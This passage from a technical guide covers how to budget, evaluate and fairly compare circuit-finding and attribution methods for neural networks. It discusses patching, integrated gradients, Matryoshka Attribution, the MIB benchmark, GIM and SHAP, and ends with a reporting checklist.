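| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 100–1,000 | 5 | 500–5,000 |
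| Integrated gradients, 30 points | 100–1,000 | 30 | 3,000–30,000 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, whole components | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Older masks, whole components, one size | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, edges | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |

Training the older masks at several sizes cost about 50 times as much as Matryoshka Attribution, which learns one ranking for every size.

Each training step takes a forward pass on the contrasting prompt, a masked forward pass and a backward pass, which together equal about four forward passes. The 500 steps for whole components take about 2,000 forward passes, well below the 10,000 for the exact checks in the opening example. Trying five learning rates would raise the total to about 10,000. Arora and colleagues found that many learning rates worked for whole components, but smaller components such as neurons needed more tuning. Adam also triples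 the memory required for the scores, which is negligible for 1,024 heads but not for billions of weights.

The mask gives one ranking for the whole task. Training a separate mask for each of the 200 prompts would take about 400,000 forward passes, twice as many as patching every head. Some rankings also work on related tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, a ranking learned from one arithmetic task often worked well on others.

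### Setting and spending a budget

Suppose the researcher in the opening example has 10,000 patched runs and wants the ten most important heads for the task as a whole. One reasonable way to spend them is as follows:

1. Time a forward pass, a backward pass and a full batch of patched runs on a few prompts. Use these times to estimate how long patching every head would take. If that is acceptable, do it and skip the remaining steps.
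2. Compute gradient estimates on all 200 prompts, average their absolute values and take the top 50 heads.
3. Patch these heads on 40 prompts, which takes 2,000 runs. Drop the heads that are clearly outside the top ten.
4. Patch the remaining heads on the other 160 prompts. If 25 are left, this takes 4,000 runs.
5. Patch 60 random heads from outside the shortlist on 30 prompts, which takes 1,800 runs.
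6. Use 1,000 runs to measure the joint effects of up to five candidate sets on all 200 prompts. The 1,200 runs left over can extend the shortlist.

In step 3, the researcher can use the standard error to judge which heads are clearly outside the top ten. If a head's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.10, its average over 40 prompts has a standard error of 0.10/√40 = 0.016. Suppose the tenth-ranked head has a well-measured effect of 0.10. A head with an average of 0.02 is five standard errors below it, so more prompts are unlikely to move that head into the top ten. A head with an average of 0.09 is less than one standard error below, so it needs more prompts. If the difference is still too small to rank the two heads after 200 prompts, the researcher should report a tie.

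The researcher can stop extending the shortlist when ten more heads add nothing to the top ten and no head in the random sample has a large effect. The random sample is meant to catch heads with misleadingly small gradients, but it can miss some. If none of the 60 sampled heads has a large effect, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unmeasured heads do, which could still be more than 40 heads. The random-subset test that accompanies AtP* gives a tighter check for single large effects.

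This procedure does not suit explanations of individual prompts. A head can matter on one prompt and not on another, so each prompt needs its own checks.

Patching everything is feasible when prompts are short. For a model with 8 billion parameters and prompts of 100 tokens, 204,800 runs take about 3.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. An Nvidia A100 running at a third of its maximum speed would finish in about 53 minutes, or 27 if it skipped the layers before each intervention. Screening would save less than an hour, which is probably less than it takes to write and test the screening code. With prompts of 1,000 tokens, the exhaustive run would take about nine hours without skipping layers, so screening is more likely to be worth the effort.

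It can also be useful to patch every head on a small set of prompts. With ten prompts, this takes 10,240 runs, about as many as checking 50 heads on all 200 prompts, and it shows directly which heads the gradients miss. Patching every whole layer on all 200 prompts takes only 32 × 200 = 6,400 runs, so there is little reason to screen layers first.

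## Comparing a combined method with existing ones

A combined method is worth the extra work only if it gives better explanations than simpler methods with the same amount of compute. A method that screens with gradients and then patches some components can be compared with at least three simpler ones: the gradient estimates alone, patched runs on randomly chosen components, and patched runs on the components with the largest estimates. All the methods should use the same prompts, candidate components, output score and replacement values. Otherwise, differences in the results may come from those choices instead of the methods.

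The researcher also has to decide in advance what counts as better. The scores closest to the exact effects don't always give the best circuit, and a ranking that finds important components may not show whether they raise or lower the output.

### Six ways to measure quality

- Mean absolute error: the average distance between a component's score and its exact effect.
- Recall of the true top k: the share of the k components with the largest exact effects that are also in the method's top k.
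- Deletion curve: the output score as the researcher starts from the full state and replaces components one by one, highest score first. A small area under the curve is good.
- Insertion curve: the output score as the researcher starts from the reference state and adds components in the same order. A large area is good.
- Sufficiency: the share of the output change that remains when the researcher keeps only the selected set.
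- Comprehensiveness: the share that disappears when the researcher removes only the selected set.

The next table gives the first four measures for the eight-component example, ranking the lower-numbered component first in ties. The areas are average heights, as a share of the full score of 10.7.

| Scores | Mean absolute error | Recall of the top three | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
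| Gradient estimates | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Gradient estimates, component 3 checked | 0.375 | 2/3 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.625 | 1/3 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Exact effects | 0 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Checking component 3 halves the mean error but leaves recall at 2/3, because the method misses component 2 both before and after the check. The exact top three components are 2, 4 and 5, while the method selects 3, 4 and 5 before the check and 1, 4 and 5 after it.

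The lower error comes entirely from component 3. The mean error over the other seven components is 3/7, or 0.43, both before and after. Anyone who claims to improve unmeasured scores, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang do for GUIDED-AP, should report the error on those scores separately.

Integrated gradients have the lowest recall in the table but the best deletion and insertion curves, better even than the exact effects. The curves depend on how components act together, and integrated gradients assign credit to the pair of components 7 and 8, which the exact effects rank last. The exact effects still correctly measure what each component does alone.

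Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree too:

| Set | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5 | 47% | 47% |
| 1, 2, 4 | 61% | 42% |
| 1, 2, 7 | 42% | 70% |

The third set does well on comprehensiveness because removing component 7 also disables component 8, but it does badly on sufficiency because keeping component 7 without component 8 gains nothing. Some papers instead define sufficiency as the share lost when only the set remains, and under that definition lower values are better.

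These disagreements also occur with real images. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) applied 14 metrics to nine attribution methods for image classifiers. Six of the metrics were supposed to measure faithfulness. No two of these six gave significantly correlated results on all three combinations of network and dataset, so if a paper reports only one of them, a different method might have scored best on another.

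### Tests with a known answer

Exact effects depend on the replacement value and the starting state, so they aren't a neutral standard for every question. A network with a known circuit is a firmer standard. InterpBench is a collection of small networks trained to contain a chosen circuit. Researchers usually grade a method by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random edge inside the circuit higher than a random edge outside it. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

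Suppose the circuit's two edges score 5 and 1, and three edges outside it score 3, 0 and 0. Pairing each circuit edge with each outside edge gives six pairs. The circuit edge scores higher in all but the pair of 1 and 3, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) extends InterpBench with eight more pairs of models and tasks. It trains a graph neural network on these to predict circuits, then tests it on pairs left out of training. Any learned method needs this split, because it could otherwise do well by memorizing circuits it has already seen. Planted circuits may also be tidier than those that form in ordinary training, so a method needs to succeed on these networks, but that alone doesn't show it would work on ordinarily trained ones.

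A weaker test that works for any architecture is to randomise the network's weights. An explanation of what the network learned should change when random weights replace the learned ones. But *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports that heat maps can look alike for trained and randomised networks even when the backward calculations behind them differ. Comparing only the final maps would miss this difference.

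### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Results from different papers are hard to compare because each uses its own tasks and settings. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark as a common standard. One of its two tracks is for methods that find circuits. It has 12 combinations of task and language model:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
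|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Multiple-choice questions | | yes | yes | yes |
| Easy science questions | | | yes | yes |
| Difficult science questions | | | | yes |
| Addition | | | | yes |
| Subtraction | | | | yes |

The track also includes an InterpBench model. Researchers can test their methods on public data, but the official leaderboard uses a secret test set. They upload either circuits of several sizes or a score for every component, and the organisers evaluate them. Keeping the test set secret prevents researchers from tuning a method on the test prompts, but they can still design it around the benchmark's metric.

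For each circuit size, the evaluation keeps the top k components, replaces the others with their values from a contrasting prompt, and computes

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with everything replaced) / (score of the whole model − score with everything replaced).

The output score is the logit difference between the two answers. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit restores none of this difference, and 1 means it restores all of it. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the components, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model difference (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

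Mueller and colleagues proposed both CPR and CMD because researchers use "circuit" to mean two different things. CPR is for those who want the parts of the model that perform the task well, and CMD is for those who want the smallest part that behaves like the model, including its mistakes.

In the benchmark's first results, integrated gradients outperformed plain attribution patching, and replacement values from contrasting prompts worked better than other common ones. In a 2025 competition based on the benchmark, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues combined several methods' scores for each edge by taking their average, minimum or maximum. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that such ensembles, along with filters that remove unstable components, were particularly effective.

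### Matryoshka's lead

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that Matryoshka Attribution, which learns a ranking from soft interventions, ranked first on the official leaderboard. When scoring edges, it averaged 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead over the second-best entry ranged from 45.9% to 343.0% across combinations of model and task.

Circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour perfectly at every size would have a CPR of about 1. An average of 5.6 means that the selected circuits favour the correct answer far more strongly than the whole model does, presumably because they leave out components that work against that answer. The runner-up's circuits must also favour the correct answer more strongly than the whole model does.

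CMD, the area between the curve and 1, treats overshoot as an error. If the area under a curve is 5.6, its CMD is at least 4.6, while a random ordering that restores nothing until it includes half of the components would have a CMD of about 0.75. Matryoshka's leading score is therefore strong evidence that it finds components that support the answer, but its circuits don't behave like the whole model.

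Arora and colleagues themselves raise two objections to CPR. First, the logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at a few circuit sizes can make up for failure at others. Second, the ten sizes are spaced roughly logarithmically, but the area is computed on a linear axis, so large circuits determine most of the score. For example, a random ordering scores about 0.25 only because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 between the last two sizes, 50% and 100%, which forms a triangle of area ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

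Their alternative, compactness, replaces faithfulness with the share of prompts on which the model still prefers the original answer when only the circuit is intact. This share can't exceed 1. Compactness is its average over circuit sizes on a logarithmic axis, which gives small circuits much more weight:

| Circuit size | Weight in CPR | Weight in compactness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9% | 33% |
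| 1% to 10% | 9% | 33% |
| 10% to 100% | 90% | 33% |

Matryoshka had the highest CPR for every type of component tested, but on compactness it either beat integrated gradients or came close behind, depending on the type. The version trained mostly on small circuits beat integrated gradients on compactness. Older masks trained for one circuit size had high CPR but were less compact than rankings from a single gradient.

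Compactness depends only on which answer has the higher logit, so a logit difference of 0.01 counts the same as one of 10, and a component that restores part of the difference without changing the answer gets no credit. A researcher who wants small circuits that match the model's confidence also needs CMD or the faithfulness curve.

A later comparison supports the concern about overshoot. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) presents a method called JuntaLearner and tests it against Matryoshka on the benchmark's public test data, scoring whole components rather than edges. The two methods nearly tied on the paper's own overall measure. JuntaLearner was ahead on CMD and behind on CPR, and most of Matryoshka's CPR lead came from faithfulness above 1. Because the test data was public, the results don't change the official ranking, and JuntaLearner's developers ran the comparison themselves. The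 paper splits the CPR area into the parts below and above 1, a practice worth copying because it shows readers how much of a score is overshoot.

### GIM and the choice of target

GIM shows how much a method's standing can depend on the target. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduced it to address a problem in attention that the paper calls self-repair. When a head attends equally to two positions that carry the same information, lowering the attention score of one shifts weight to the other, so the head's output stays the same and the gradient is zero. Both positions then look unimportant, although the head needs one of them.

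GIM changes the backward pass by computing the softmax gradients at a different temperature, holding the statistics of the normalisation layers fixed, and normalising the gradients. The paper reports state-of-the-art results in finding circuits.

Zhang and Wang then compared its scores with the exact effects of single components. The errors below are again averages over the five components with the largest exact effects. In the greater-than task, the model must continue a sentence with a number larger than an earlier one.

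| Model and task | Attribution patching | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.07% | 54.71% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.34% | 34.07% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82% | 89.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.51% | 21.17% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06% | 41.35% |

GIM did worse on 12 of the 13 combinations tested. In the last row, the one exception, it had a lower error than attribution patching but found fewer of the most important heads.

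This probably follows from GIM's purpose. If two positions can replace each other, changing either one alone has no effect, so a method that gives both a high score is wrong by that standard. But the high scores are useful for building a circuit, which needs at least one of the two.

The type of component tested can also affect a comparison. Arora and colleagues found that Matryoshka and the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly but ranked MLP blocks differently. A test that covered only attention heads would have missed most of the difference.

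### Importance and direction in SHAP scores

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether a method ranks features by the size of their effects and whether it predicts which way each feature pushes the output. A single accuracy figure would mix these two properties together.

They used film reviews, GPT-2 small and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features in layer 7. They trained two classifiers to predict a review's sentiment from these features, one linear and one with a hidden layer, and explained the classifiers' outputs with SHAP and other methods. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful". The table gives the rank correlations between the methods' scores and these changes.

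| Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, classifier with a hidden layer | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients, classifier with a hidden layer | 0.278 | −0.046 |

Only the four correlations above 0.2 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. SHAP was somewhat informative about importance but not about direction, and the classifier's weights showed the opposite pattern.

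Averaging scores over reviews may explain much of SHAP's failure to identify the direction of a feature's effect. For a linear classifier, a feature's SHAP score on one review is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation in a background sample. Averaged over many reviews, this difference is close to zero, and its sign depends partly on chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of +2 and an average activation of 0.50 in the test reviews and 0.53 in the background sample. Its average SHAP score is 2 × (0.50 − 0.53) = −0.06, although increasing the feature always raises the classifier's output.

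Scores for individual reviews predicted direction better than the averages did. They also seemed much better at predicting importance, with a correlation of 0.414 for the linear classifier, compared with −0.269 for the averages. But many features with high average scores were inactive in a given review, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. When Xie and Al-Moubayed included only active features, the correlations were 0.202 for individual scores and 0.285 for averages. The apparent advantage in predicting importance had come from knowing which features were active, but individual scores still predicted direction better.

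They also edited sentences so they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, the methods distinguished the features that had changed from others with an AUROC of 0.792, but when they deleted the only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.520, barely above chance.

The attribution methods agreed with one another more than with the interventions. On the classifier with a hidden layer, the correlations between SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, while their correlations with the importance measured by intervention were between 0.20 and 0.28. Two attribution methods can make the same error, so their agreement can't replace an exact check.

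However, the low correlations depend on more than SHAP's accuracy, because SHAP explained the added classifiers while the interventions changed GPT-2. Even a perfect explanation of a classifier could predict GPT-2's behaviour badly if the two models use the features differently. A fairer test would have used SHAP to explain the same logit difference that the interventions measured. The study also covers only one small model, one layer and one dataset.

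### Testing a method with its own intervention

A method has an advantage in any test that repeats the method's own measurements. Suppose the later layers add the outputs of two neurons, P and Q. P outputs 6 on a given prompt and 5 on average, and Q outputs 3 on the same prompt and 0 on average.

| Replacement | Effect of P | Effect of Q | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −6 | −3 | P |
| Mean | −1 | −3 | Q |

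A method that sets neurons to zero will be perfect in a test that does the same, and wrong in a test that sets them to their means. The reverse holds for a method that uses means. HETA has a similar advantage in tests that perturb tokens.

The control is to evaluate the final explanation on new prompts, with at least one replacement that the method did not use. It also helps to include a ranking of the components by the directly measured effect of the method's own intervention. If this ranking does as well as the combined score, the gradients have added nothing except perhaps speed. When a method is presented as estimating the effect of one particular intervention, the test has to use that intervention, and the relevant result is the error on components whose effects were not measured.

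Smaller choices can also make a comparison circular. For the edited sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP's ordinary background sample rather than the activations before the edit. Using those activations would have made every score proportional to the change in activation, which the methods were supposed to detect, so the AUROC would have been too high. They also chose the unchanged features at random. Choosing them from the features with the largest average SHAP scores would have made the AUROC too low.

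### Untuned baselines and unequal compute

Researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method than the baselines. Suppose a score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02 between settings that are all equally good. The best of 20 settings will look about 0.037 better than average, so a method with 20 attempts will tend to beat an equally good baseline with one. Researchers can control for this by trying the same number of settings for each method on validation prompts, then comparing each method's best setting on new prompts. Arora and colleagues did part of this by retuning the gradient baselines instead of copying the benchmark's published results.

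Differences in compute can be just as misleading. Zhang and Wang's five-step curvature correction takes ten backward passes per head, while attribution patching takes one, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the curvature correction was a good use of the extra nine. They therefore also compared the correction with integrated gradients at ten points, which also takes ten backward passes. The correction won on two of the nine combinations of model and task and tied on the other seven, a much smaller advantage than it had over attribution patching.

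A fair comparison includes the computation used for training, tuning and exact measurements, and reports both the number of passes and the running time on the same hardware. It should also test several limits on the number of patched runs, because a method that performs best with 50 runs may not with 500.

### Unnatural inputs and small samples

Deleting parts of an input can produce an input unlike those the network was trained on, and the output may change for that reason alone. Suppose removing the 20% of pixels ranked most important lowers a class probability from 0.9 to 0.3, and removing a random 20% lowers it to 0.4. Only the additional drop of 0.1 is evidence for the ranking. Every deletion or insertion test should therefore include a random ordering as a baseline.

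Stassin and colleagues added three dummy maps to their comparison for a similar purpose. One was random, one marked only edges, and one was a bright spot in the centre of every image. None of them depends on the classifier, so a metric that ranks any of them above a serious method is suspect for that comparison.

Stassin and colleagues replaced pixels with black, white, random and uniform values, and found that the choice significantly affected the metrics. Repeating a test with several replacements shows whether the choice changes which method scores best. Another problem is that gradient maps tend to scatter their highest scores over isolated pixels, and such maps outperformed the others most of the time. Stassin and colleagues suggest comparing only methods that produce similar maps. Averaging every map over regions of the same size before deleting pixels might allow broader comparisons.

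For internal components, values from contrasting prompts reduce the problem but, as described earlier, don't remove it.

The smaller the difference between two methods, the more prompts are needed to detect it. Zhang and Wang found that their estimates of average error reduction settled after about 10 to 15 prompts. That was enough to detect their large improvements, but comparing two similar methods requires many more. Suppose the difference between two methods averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts. With 25 prompts, the standard error is 0.10/√25 = 0.02, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 0.005, and the difference is four standard errors from zero.

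Both methods should run on the same prompts, and the analysis should use the difference between their scores on each prompt. Some prompts are harder than others for every method, and taking differences removes much of this variation. Comparing a new method with many baselines makes a chance win more likely. If eight baselines are exactly as good as the new method, eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of finding at least one false difference. Arora and colleagues used a paired test and corrected for the number of comparisons, and Matryoshka's lead on the public test data remained significant.

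### A minimum reporting list

A reader can judge a comparison if the researcher reports:

1. the question that the explanation should answer, and the main metric for it, fixed before the final test;
2. the components, output score, replacement value and starting state;
3. the number of prompts used for tuning, for computing the scores and for testing, with no overlap between the three;
4. the mean absolute error, separately for measured and unmeasured components, and the recall of the true top k;
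5. the effects of keeping and of removing the selected set at several sizes, with any overshoot shown separately;
6. the results of gradients alone, exact checks alone, a random ordering and the best existing method, all with the same amount of tuning;
7. the total number of forward and backward passes, including training and tuning, with the running time, memory and hardware;
8. the results with at least one replacement value that the method did not use;
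9. the average difference between methods on the same prompts, with a confidence interval, and the variation between random seeds if the method uses them;
10. every task and model tested, including those on which the new method lost.
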